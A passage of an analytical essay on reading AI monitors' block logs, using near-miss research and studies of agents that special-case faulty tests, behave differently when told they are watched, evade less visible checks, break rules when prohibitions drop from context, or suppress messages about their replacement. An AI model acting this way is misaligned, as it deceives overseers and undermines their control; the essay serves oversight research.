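The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds, is one of the best-known collections of near misses. According to the FAA, pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report anything they believe compromised safety. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA offers limited immunity. The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975 but decided to have NASA receive the reports because NASA has no power to enforce the rules. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), this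 arrangement was also meant to keep everyone involved anonymous.

The objectives in NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* include storing reports so that analysts can retrieve them, carrying out special studies and passing the findings to the people responsible for aviation safety. These tasks don't require knowing how often incidents happen, and the reports couldn't show it. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* relays NASA's warning about a set of 50 reports on drones. The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people in aviation don't know that the system exists.

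The petroleum industry keeps a record much more like an intervention log. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) sorts safety indicators into tiers. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, describes Tier 3 as near-miss indicators. One of them is the number of demands on safety systems, which, divided by time, gives the demand rate from the first section. A relief valve that opens as designed and prevents harm still adds one to the count. Instruments can record the opening whether or not anyone wants to report it.

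The standard, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, requires a statistically valid indicator to have a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, a normalization factor and a fairly consistent group of reporters. A raw count of blocks can fail most of these requirements even if it is collected automatically, because the monitor, the amount of work and the group of users can all change.

### Heinrich's triangle

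In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle with the 300 at the bottom, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top.

Yorio and Moore (2018) note in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check his ratio. Other researchers found different ratios. In the 1970s, Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found ten minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious injury. West German records suggested 70,000 near accidents for every death. Some kinds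 of work don't produce a triangle at all. Railway maintenance workers, for example, are more likely to have a near miss or be killed than to suffer something in between, according to Wright.

Even a ratio that fits last year's data may not hold once somebody intervenes. Suppose a monitor blocks 600 actions a month: 500 downloads from sites that are not on an approved list, 90 deletions that go too far, and ten attempts to publish private data. The company adds the missing sites to the list, and blocks fall to 100 a month. There are still ten attempts a month to publish private data, though they would also have fallen by five-sixths if the triangle's ratio had held.

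Much the same thing seems to happen in industry. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes industries where counts of minor incidents have levelled off but large fatal accidents still sometimes come as a surprise. Wright cites unpublished work by the safety researcher Hale on a Dutch chemical plant where almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs. Better handrails would have reduced these injuries without making an explosion any less likely.

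### The common-cause hypothesis

Wright separates Heinrich's ratio from the common-cause hypothesis, a narrower claim that near misses and accidents have the same causes in similar proportions. The hypothesis can be true even if the ratio keeps changing. For example, a train driver whose attention lapses may pass a red signal. At some signals the track layout keeps other trains out of the way, but at others the same lapse could cause a collision. Similarly, an agent that misjudges what a user has authorised may delete a spare folder in one project and a production database in another.

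Heinrich supported the hypothesis with an analysis of 50,000 accidents, but he assigned each a single cause, apparently without a second opinion. Later editions of the book dropped the analysis. The 1980 edition, which had co-authors, argued the opposite, reporting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities.

For a better test, Wright collected 240 incidents involving drivers at one British train company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright read the reports, assigned 750 causes from a list of 21 and compared the share of each cause across the three groups. Only poor training, inadequate procedures and knowledge-based errors (roughly, mistakes in working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation) differed significantly, and all three made up a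 larger share of the causes in incidents with deaths or injuries than in near misses. Wright concluded that the data gave the hypothesis qualified support.

I would expect a difference to be easy to miss in data like these.

 

The 17 worst incidents accounted for only 78 of the 750 causes. If a cause had made up 20% of those 78 and 10% of the causes in each of the other two groups, the test would probably have missed the difference. Wright also used a stricter threshold to allow for many comparisons, which reduces false findings of a difference but makes a hypothesis of no difference harder to reject. When Wright sorted the causes into four broad categories, none differed significantly, but two would have at the usual 5% threshold.

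Differences in how the company investigated incidents could have had the opposite effect. Panels of senior managers investigated all 17 of the worst incidents, while more than half the near misses came from drivers' confidential reports. The worst incidents had an average of 4.6 causes each and the near misses 2.9, perhaps only because the panels looked harder, so Wright compared shares rather than counts. But a panel may also find different kinds of causes, since a driver who describes a lapse may not know that the procedures were inadequate. The three significant differences could therefore come from the investigations.

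*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the comparison for signals passed at danger on Dutch railways and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) found partial support for the hypothesis in 16 French reports on serious near misses. This evidence is weaker because the reports included no accidents for comparison.

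### Near misses and deaths in American mines

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, tested whether minor events predict severe ones at the same workplace. They used records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012, and compared the number of lesser events at a mine in one year with whether anyone died there in the next. The table shows how much one more event of each kind multiplied the odds of a death:

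| One more event in a year | Without adjustment | Adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Near misses predicted deaths, but mostly because mines with more hours of work had more of both. After the adjustment, one more near miss raised the odds of a death by only 2%. Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower limits, because the adjustment may also remove part of a real effect. A company that compares teams of agents has the same problem, because a team whose agents take ten times as many actions will probably have more blocks and more incidents, even if its agents are no more dangerous per action.

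Researchers can also easily miscalculate how many minor events are equivalent to one severe event. Moore and colleagues calculate that about 83 near misses would raise the risk as much as one permanently disabling injury. But in their model each near miss multiplies the odds by 1.08, so about 25 would be enough.

The kinds of accidents in the two groups were very different:

| Type of accident | Share of deaths | Share of near misses |
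|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | under 0.3% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 73.2% |
| Hoisting | under 1.4% | 13.5% |

This doesn't refute the common-cause hypothesis, because "roof fall" describes what happened rather than why. Much of the difference probably comes from the reporting rules. Mines must report an unplanned roof fall or a hoist failure even if nobody is hurt, but Yorio and Moore's list of such events doesn't include a truck that nearly hits someone. A monitor's log has similar gaps, such as the file edits that never reached the classifier in Ji and colleagues' stress test.

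### Comparing causes in an intervention log

A company could test the common-cause hypothesis on its own agents before treating minor blocks as a warning of severe incidents. It would identify the causes of all its incidents and of a random sample of confirmed blocked attempts. These causes might include overeagerness, a factual mistake or instructions that an attacker planted. If planted instructions caused 2% of the blocked attempts but 30% of the incidents, a fall in the total number of blocks would be weak evidence that the risk of an incident had fallen.

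Wright's difficulties suggest that the company should investigate blocks as thoroughly as incidents, or the incidents will seem to have more causes. It also needs at least two people to assign causes independently, because Wright's two coders agreed on 29 causes but disagreed on eight in a trial of 14 incidents. Finally, it should keep cases with outside causes. Wright left out 46 incidents that involved the public, such as vandalism or drivers misusing level crossings, because the study was about the company's staff. An analyst who left out attacks on agents in the same way might discard the cause of the worst incidents.

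Severity should be recorded separately from cause, with one field for what happened and another for what could have happened. Hale argued that only near misses with the potential to become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents. A study of 371 blood transfusion errors, which Wright reviews, is consistent with this. The causes of near misses and actual events differed significantly at the lowest level of actual or potential harm, but not at the two higher levels. The significance threshold was strict (0.001), so the study could have missed smaller differences.

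But potential severity is hard to judge. When railway staff rated their own reports, they said a third of the incidents could have killed someone. Wright suspects that some exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and that others imagined everything going wrong at once. A separate scale used by the system's administrators also proved unreliable. For AI agents, replaying the blocked actions would be a better way to rate potential severity than a reviewer's guess.

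### Two readings of a block

When a monitor blocks a real attempt, that is evidence both that the monitor works and that the model tried something forbidden. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people tend to notice the reassuring part of such evidence. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

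In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses and then asked everyone to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. A team that sees months of blocks and no incidents could likewise give its agent more freedom without evidence that the agent has become safer.

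Feeling safer after a block isn't always a mistake. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its agent makes 10 attempts per million actions, like model A, or 500, like model B. It also doesn't know whether its monitor misses 50% of attempts or 1%. If it considers all four combinations equally likely, it should expect about 65 incidents per million actions. The first action it examines turns out to be a real attempt that the monitor blocked:

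| | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monitor is the better one | 50% | 66% |
| Chance that the agent is like model B | 50% | 98% |
| Expected incidents per million actions | 65 | 86 |
| Expected incidents per million with no monitor | 255 | 490 |

The company should now trust its monitor more but also expect more incidents, because the block is stronger evidence about how often the agent makes attempts than about how well the monitor catches them. If the company had already known that the agent made 255 attempts per million actions, the same block would have been reassuring, lowering the expected number of incidents from 65 to about 44. A block is therefore worrying unless the attempt rate is well established.

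An article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make a system look robust, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look fragile. People can see the same event either way, and the wording of a log entry may affect which they choose. For example, "threat blocked" suggests resilience, while "agent tried to delete 40 customer records" suggests vulnerability.

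### Rewards for low counts

People disclose less when a report can hurt them. At the train company Wright studied, a driver who passed three signals at danger lost their driving duties. Wright found that drivers gave as little evidence as possible, and 22% of the investigations into these incidents contained too little information to identify causes. The figure was 9% for formal inquiries and under 4% for incidents that drivers reported confidentially. Wright interviewed the drivers who made confidential reports, which probably explains part of the difference.

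BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam debris damaged it, launched during a period when NASA recorded few near misses.

An agent can't decide to keep a block out of the log, but the people who run the monitor can lower the count of blocks without changing the agent, by relaxing the monitor or adding rules that let actions bypass it. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of blocks has a reason to do both. Reports of actions the monitor missed still depend on people, as Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions did. If employees expected blame for what their agents did, they would probably report fewer misses, and the monitor would seem to catch a larger share of attempts than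 it does.

### Reporting rules for AI developers

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An action that a monitor stopped would not normally qualify.

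California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closer to covering near misses. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and three of the term's four definitions require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This definition doesn't require harm, so a blocked attempt could qualify. But it wouldn't cover most of the ordinary blocks in an intervention log, or the attempts in the first section's coding session, where the agent deceived nobody.

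## How monitoring changes the behaviour being measured

A company that uses its monitor's log to predict how a model would act without the monitor assumes that the monitor hasn't affected the model's behaviour. This assumption can be wrong. The model may act differently because it has information about the monitor. Developers may also have trained it with a monitor in place, or picked it over other versions because the monitor blocked it less often.

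### Telling a model about the monitor

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks that no one could complete honestly. One test in each task demanded a wrong answer, so a program that followed the specification would fail it. Any program that passed had cheated, and Sonnet always did this by writing a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the model's standing instructions:

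| Added sentence | Tasks with a cheat, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Honest work didn't suffer. Sonnet passed 29 of 30 solvable tasks both with and without the notice about an AI reviewer.

The notices may have worked as a warning, or the model may have learned from them that special cases count as cheating. The plain instruction, which didn't mention monitoring, had the largest effect, which supports the second explanation. But "This session is recorded" contains no rule and still reduced cheats from 22 to 6, so the model probably responds to observation as well. With only 60 tasks, the difference between one cheat and six could be chance.

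The size of the effect matters more than its cause to someone reading a log. If a monitor had blocked all eight cheats in the sessions with the AI reviewer notice, the limit *H*₁ + *I* would put the latent failure rate at no more than 13%. But the model cheated on 37% of the same tasks when nobody mentioned a reviewer.

The real gap may be wider, because a model that hasn't been told about monitoring may still suspect it. Only one of Ghosh's 570 transcripts without a notice contained a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) has a stricter comparison group, in which agents were told that nobody was observing or recording them. Another group was told that researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring the session, which helps separate the effect of monitoring from that of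 an audience.

The effect probably also varies between models. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, cheated on two of the 60 tasks when it wasn't given the notice about the AI reviewer and on one when it was, which is too few to show whether the notice had an effect.

A cautious model might also move its attempts to places the log doesn't cover. Ghosh tested this by giving Sonnet a command line that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four cheats in that test used it. But even if a third of all cheats used it, a sample of four would include none of them about 20% of the time.

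An agent that has been told it is monitored can change its behaviour further when the monitor contacts it during the session. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a forbidden side goal and told them to expect live oversight. The agents achieved the goal in 46.0% of runs when no monitor contacted them, and in 20.7% when one questioned them about their actions.

### Caution or reliance on the monitor

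An agent that expects a monitor to stop anything dangerous might take less care. For example, it could look up who owns a job on a shared cluster before cancelling it. But if the monitor will block a mistaken cancellation and let the agent carry on, just trying the command may be quicker.

The experiments above found caution but weren't suited to finding reliance. Ghosh's notices described a recording or a later review, which might expose cheating but wouldn't prevent it. Shan and colleagues' monitor could ask questions but couldn't block anything. To look for reliance, researchers would have to tell agents that a monitor will stop harmful actions before they run.

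The two effects bias a log in opposite directions. Suppose a company finds an attempt in 1% of monitored sessions. If the model is as cautious as Sonnet was after the AI reviewer notice, attempts would appear in 2.75% of unmonitored sessions. If the model relies on the monitor and makes twice as many attempts because of it, the figure would be 0.5%.

A company can test for both without extra risk to anyone by keeping the monitor on in every session but telling the agent about it in only half of them, chosen at random. It should compare the share of sessions with at least one attempt, because the first block reveals the monitor to agents in either group. If the true shares were 1% and 2.75%, 1,000 sessions in each group would be enough to detect the difference about four times in five. The test will underestimate the effect if the model has already learned in training that products of this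 kind have monitors.

### Training behind a safety filter

A system can also develop something close to reliance on a monitor it has no information about. The clearest evidence comes from robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Developers often put a safety filter between the policy and the robot to keep the robot from crashing during training.

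Suppose a policy proposes driving at full speed towards a wall. The filter brakes, the robot goes around the wall and reaches its goal, and the policy receives its reward with no sign that its proposal was dangerous. Cao and colleagues add that when a filter substitutes a fixed safe action, what happens next doesn't depend on the proposal, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

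Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured what happens when such a filter is no longer there. They trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles, with a filter that corrected any action likely to cause a collision. They then ran the finished policies without the filter, both in the same setting and in teams of 16 with two obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision:

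| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard method plus the filter's answers in invented near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| Corrected actions plus the filter's answers in invented near-collisions | 0% | 7% |

Under the standard policy, every robot in the three-robot teams reached its goal. But the policy had never learned to avoid collisions, because the action aliasing described earlier credited its dangerous proposals with safe outcomes. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy only on the corrected actions, collisions fell to 8%.

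The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policies' training data contained none. This mattered most in the crowded setting, where even the policy trained on corrected actions collided in every episode. To supply the missing examples, Gadipudi and colleagues made up near-collisions and trained the policy on how the filter would respond to each.

A log of corrections would have shown how much the policy relies on its filter, because a policy that collides in 98% of episodes without the filter must need correction in nearly all of them. An incident count from the filtered robots would have missed this, since it would have been close to zero. The intervention limit holds here because the policy doesn't know about the filter.

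Some developers never intend to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a good enough filter, and still combined with it, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary corrections, and the researchers consider it critical to use the same filter after training. These results don't conflict with the 98%, since a policy that works very well with its filter can still be dangerous without it.

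Unlike these robots, which start from nothing and learn about danger only from their own experience, a language model has read many accounts of deleted databases and leaked passwords before it ever acts as an agent. The 98% figure is therefore not a forecast for coding agents. But the same problem could arise if developers trained an agent with a blocking monitor and rewarded it only for finishing the task. A blocked attempt would set the agent back a step or two, so training would do little to discourage such attempts.

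### Penalties for triggering the filter

An obvious remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Gadipudi and colleagues tested an existing method that does this and also penalises robots for getting too close to obstacles or each other. It worked well with one robot and four obstacles, where the robot collided in 2.7% of episodes after they removed the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, the penalties reduced the collision rate from 98.3% to 44.0%, but the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 100% to 11.4%. The policy mostly learned not to move, because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to an obstacle or another robot.

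Wagener and colleagues found that a penalty can also fail because of when the filter intervenes. They trained a simulated robot that was rewarded for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Whenever the filter intervened, the learner received a penalty and the episode ended for the learner. One filter used a simple prediction of the height after the next action, while the others used a planner that predicted several steps ahead.

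With the simple filter, the robot never broke the height rule during training, but when Wagener and colleagues removed the filter, the policy was consistently unsafe. Policies trained with the planners stayed safe without them.

The likely reason is that the simple filter sometimes intervened too late. A penalty can teach a policy to choose a different action only if the filter still permits one. If the robot is already falling and the filter would reject every action, the policy can no longer avoid the penalty. It could have avoided the penalty by acting differently earlier, but the behaviour that leads to the penalty may still yield more reward overall.

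Wagener and colleagues show this with a small example. A policy can take a safe path worth nothing, or earn 1 point and then reach a state where every action triggers the filter. A penalty of size *R* arrives *T* steps later, and each step of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor *γ*, which is less than 1. The risky path is worth

1 − *γ*ᵀ*R*

With *γ* = 0.9, a penalty of 1 point and a delay of one step, the net gain from the risky path is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the best policy takes it every time. A penalty of 10 points would prevent that at a delay of one step but not at 22 steps, because discounting would reduce it to less than 1 point. Very large penalties can also make learning unstable.

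Suppose developers reward a coding agent for each stage of a data migration, and the monitor blocks only the final step because the plan required deleting the original records. The penalty may not outweigh the earlier rewards, so the agent may still favour that plan. If the monitor checked the plan earlier, the agent would have time to choose another.

The intervention rate during training can also be misleading. Cao and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. The filter's backup controller always steered the cart back to the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, because the task required moving the cart away from the centre and the filter kept steering it back. A company whose block rate falls and then levels off during training should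 check whether some tasks reward actions the monitor blocks.

### Block counts as a target

Developers can shape a model's behaviour through their choice of which version to release, even if they don't train it on the monitor's decisions. Suppose a company releases whichever candidate has the fewest blocks. A model that makes fewer attempts will have fewer blocks if nothing else changes, but a low count can also have other causes, and this selection method favours a low count regardless of the cause.

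Chance is one of these reasons. If ten versions behave identically and each can expect 60 blocks in 10,000 actions, the lowest count among them will be about 48 on average. The company would see an improvement of 20% where there was none. A fresh test of the chosen version would correct this mistake, but not the ones in the next table, which starts from the earlier example of an agent with 60 blocks in 10,000 actions:

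| In 10,000 actions | Current model | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 24 | 12 | 36 | 40 |
| Attempts blocked | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total blocks | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts missed | 4 | 2 | 6 | 30 |

The monitor blocks each of the three candidates 50 times, so someone choosing by block count couldn't tell the best from the worst. Candidate 1 makes half as many attempts as the current model. Candidate 2 makes more attempts but writes its harmless commands in a way that causes fewer false alarms. Candidate 3 makes the most attempts, and the monitor misses three-quarters of them.

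The block count may have been a reasonable guide before the company used it to make decisions, because the versions differed mainly in how often they made attempts. Repeatedly selecting versions with low counts weakens the link between blocks and attempts. Two-thirds of the current model's blocks are false alarms, so changing how the model writes ordinary commands may lower the count more easily than changing what it attempts.

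Ghosh reviews earlier research which found that training a model against its monitor can remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Choosing among finished models applies weaker pressure, but in the same direction if the company repeats it over many generations.

The company can reduce the problem by leaving some of its measurements out when it chooses a candidate. For instance, it could select candidates by block count and then audit a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. In a sample of 3,000, graders who caught every one would find an average of 0.6 missed attempts for Candidate 1, 1.8 for Candidate 2 and nine for Candidate 3. The audit would usually expose Candidate 3 but wouldn't reliably separate the other two. If the company also starts selecting on the audit results, it will need another measure to check them.

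### Changes in what the monitor catches

A monitor's detection rate can fall even if nobody selects for that and the monitor stays the same. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts per million actions. Eighty are obvious mistakes, of which the monitor catches 95%, and 20 are subtle ones, of which it catches 35%. Developers then improve the agent so that it makes only 20 obvious mistakes:

| Per million actions | Before | After |
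|---|---|---|
| Obvious attempts | 80 | 20 |
| Subtle attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts blocked | 83 | 26 |
| Attempts missed | 17 | 14 |
| Detection rate | 83% | 65% |

The agent is better, but by less than a reader would conclude from the log, because blocked attempts fall by 69% and missed attempts by only 18%. An analyst who still used the old detection rate would estimate that the monitor now missed about five attempts per million actions, when it really missed 14. If the new version also made ten additional subtle attempts, misses would rise from the old version's 17 to about 21, while blocked attempts would still fall by almost two-thirds.

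Ghosh's experiments show how much detection can depend on the form of an attempt. One automatic rule searched programs written by Sonnet and other models for values copied from the tests. It caught 20 of the 44 cheats in a held-out set and missed the rest because they used special cases that didn't contain those values. A language model that judged the same kind of cheating caught all 55 cheats in the full set. If a new model cheated half as often but never copied a value, the rule would detect no cheating. Yu and colleagues note that agents may also switch to other tools or unchecked routes when blocked.

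Some monitors change as the agent learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues trained agents in five small simulated environments behind a shield, a filter that rules out risky actions. They recalculated the shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience so far. At first there was so little data that nearly every action seemed unsafe. The first update changed the shield so much that the agent was effectively in a different environment, and in three of the five simulations its rewards fell temporarily while it adapted.

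The agent adapts to each new shield, so it may behave differently from one version to the next. A company that regularly updates its monitor using recent logs would have the same problem.

### Reasons for a falling block rate

A new model that is blocked less often is not necessarily better behaved, and greater ability is a poor guide to which model will behave better. In Ghosh's tests, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the more capable Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the less capable Haiku 5.5.

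The tasks can matter more than the model. Sonnet cheated on 43% of the tasks with one faulty test but on none of those with two tests that contradicted each other, because a single special case couldn't satisfy both. A company whose users moved from the first kind of task to the second would see successful cheating disappear without any change in the model.

Several causes can also act at once, so a company needs to hold some of them fixed while it checks the others. The table gives an observation that would point to each cause:

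| Explanation for fewer blocks | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer attempts | On the same tasks and with the same monitor, graders find fewer real attempts among both the blocked and the allowed actions |
| The tasks are easier | The old model also has fewer blocks when it runs the new tasks |
| The monitor is weaker | The old version of the monitor blocks more of the new model's actions than the current version does |
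| The attempts are less visible | With the same monitor, an audit finds that it misses a larger share of the new model's attempts |
| The model causes fewer false alarms | Graders confirm a larger share of the blocks, but the number of real attempts has not fallen |
| The model is cautious because it knows about the monitor | Attempts are more common in randomly chosen sessions that do not mention the monitor |

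## From an attempt rate to a claim about the model's disposition

Even after an analyst rules out all those other explanations, an attempt rate describes only what a model did in the logged sessions. A company usually wants to know the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave under stated conditions, including when there is no monitor. Philosophers have long debated how dispositions relate to what actually happens, and one of their standard examples closely resembles a monitored agent.

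### Packed glass and shy chameleons

A glass can be fragile even if it wouldn't break when struck. *How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) gives the example of a glass cup with packing inside that holds its shape. The cup is still fragile because it would break if struck without the packing, so fragility can't be defined simply as breaking when struck. Johnston calls this masking. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) makes a similar point about poison, using the term "antidote" from Bird's 1998 paper. Arsenic is still poisonous when someone survives it by taking an antidote.

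A monitor masks a model's disposition in the same way, because it stops the harm without changing the model. Johnston describes a cup breaking in stages. A few bonds break, then the cup deforms, and then many bonds break and it shatters. The packing prevents only the deformation, so a packed cup could still have a few broken bonds after a blow. A blocked attempt is similar evidence of the model's disposition, since it is the first stage of a process that the monitor cut short.

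Some philosophers reject this description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Choi and Gundersen argue that packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. For a monitored agent, this is mostly a dispute about wording, because both sides agree on what would happen without the packing. Still, the dispute is a good reason to state the conditions in any claim about a model's disposition.

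The analogy is imperfect because glass can't respond to its packing the way a model can respond to a monitor. Johnston describes a closer parallel, a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but turns red whenever someone is about to look at it. Similarly, a model might make no attempts whenever it has information about a monitor. Its log would then contain nothing like the packed cup's broken bonds.

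Johnston gives a similar example from the human eye. Rhodopsin, a light-sensitive chemical in the retina, is crimson until light bleaches it, but people can see the crimson in light too weak to bleach it. A company can likewise observe its model with as few signs of monitoring as possible, for example in randomly chosen sessions that don't mention the monitor.

Another account treats dispositions as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman hold that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. An attempt rate is a proportion of this kind. It is difficult to decide which cases to include and how much weight to give each. In a log, users unintentionally decide this through the tasks they give the agent.

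### The same models under different conditions

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, show how much an attempt rate can depend on conditions. They ran five models on simulated tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release, that the agent could always complete within the rules. In half the runs, the software replaced the agent's record of the session with a summary that kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions. In half the runs, a tool that would break the rules became available partway through. The table shows how often an agent did something unauthorised that took effect, with 300 runs in each group:

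| | No forbidden tool available | Forbidden tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has the rules | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary leaves out the rules | 0% | 55% |

Ying and colleagues counted only actions that took effect, which was impossible without the forbidden tool, so the two zeros are not evidence of good behaviour. When the tool was available, nothing stopped the agent from using it, so the other two figures are also the share of runs that contained a successful attempt. The same models crossed the boundary in 9% or 55% of runs, depending on whether they still had the rules.

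Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task, all with the forbidden tool and pressure to finish. When the rules were missing from the context, agents broke them in 62% of runs, ranging from 20% for managing access rights to 100% for handling a faulty software release. When the rules were present, agents never broke them in 250 runs. They also never broke them in 100 runs where the context was shortened to a summary that kept the rules, so shortening the context did not itself cause the violations.

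The researchers removed the rules from the summaries on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary summaries omit them. But a company that changed how its software summarises long sessions could see many more blocks without any change in the model.

Task difficulty can matter as much, as the differences between groups of tasks in Boundary-Bench suggested. Bouke derives the 47-fold ratio between unsolved and solved tasks from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, by dividing each group's share of the tasks discussed on the message board by the number of tasks in the group:

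(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

If the agents had discussed 100 tasks, for example, these would have included 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the 700 solved ones (1%). This ratio of about 47 to 1 is the same however many tasks they discussed. Since 93% is rounded, the ratio could be anything from about 44 to 51. The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

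Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, because agents that reasoned for longer also used the board more. Bouke estimates from a chart in OpenAI's report that almost no agents used the board at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings and about 7% did at the highest.

The software and instructions around the model mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a released product instead of the simpler ones OpenAI uses to test research models. Neither rate is the model's true rate. The lower one is relevant to a customer of the product, and the higher one to a researcher planning another evaluation like the first.

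### The AI Security Institute's study of environmental factors

If rates vary this much, how they change between conditions may tell us more than any single rate. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes this approach. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could make a model do almost anything. Running the test with and without a threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations.

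Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picked out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert about an AI system as spam.

The experiment varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they affected what a goal-directed model could gain from misbehaving. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether anyone was threatening to replace the model, and whether people would review its actions. The six non-strategic factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of.

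The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The researchers then estimated each factor's effect with a regression:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

The term *b* sets the starting level for a particular model and setting, and each *c* is the effect of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds would raise the rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

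Strategic and non-strategic factors each accounted for about half of the variation the regression explained. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out that a different choice of factors might have changed this split, so the split is hard to interpret.

The results for individual factors are more useful. A stated goal and a conflict between goals each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Instructions about avoiding disapproved actions, or about consulting people rather than acting alone, also had large effects. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflict, although this varied a lot between models.

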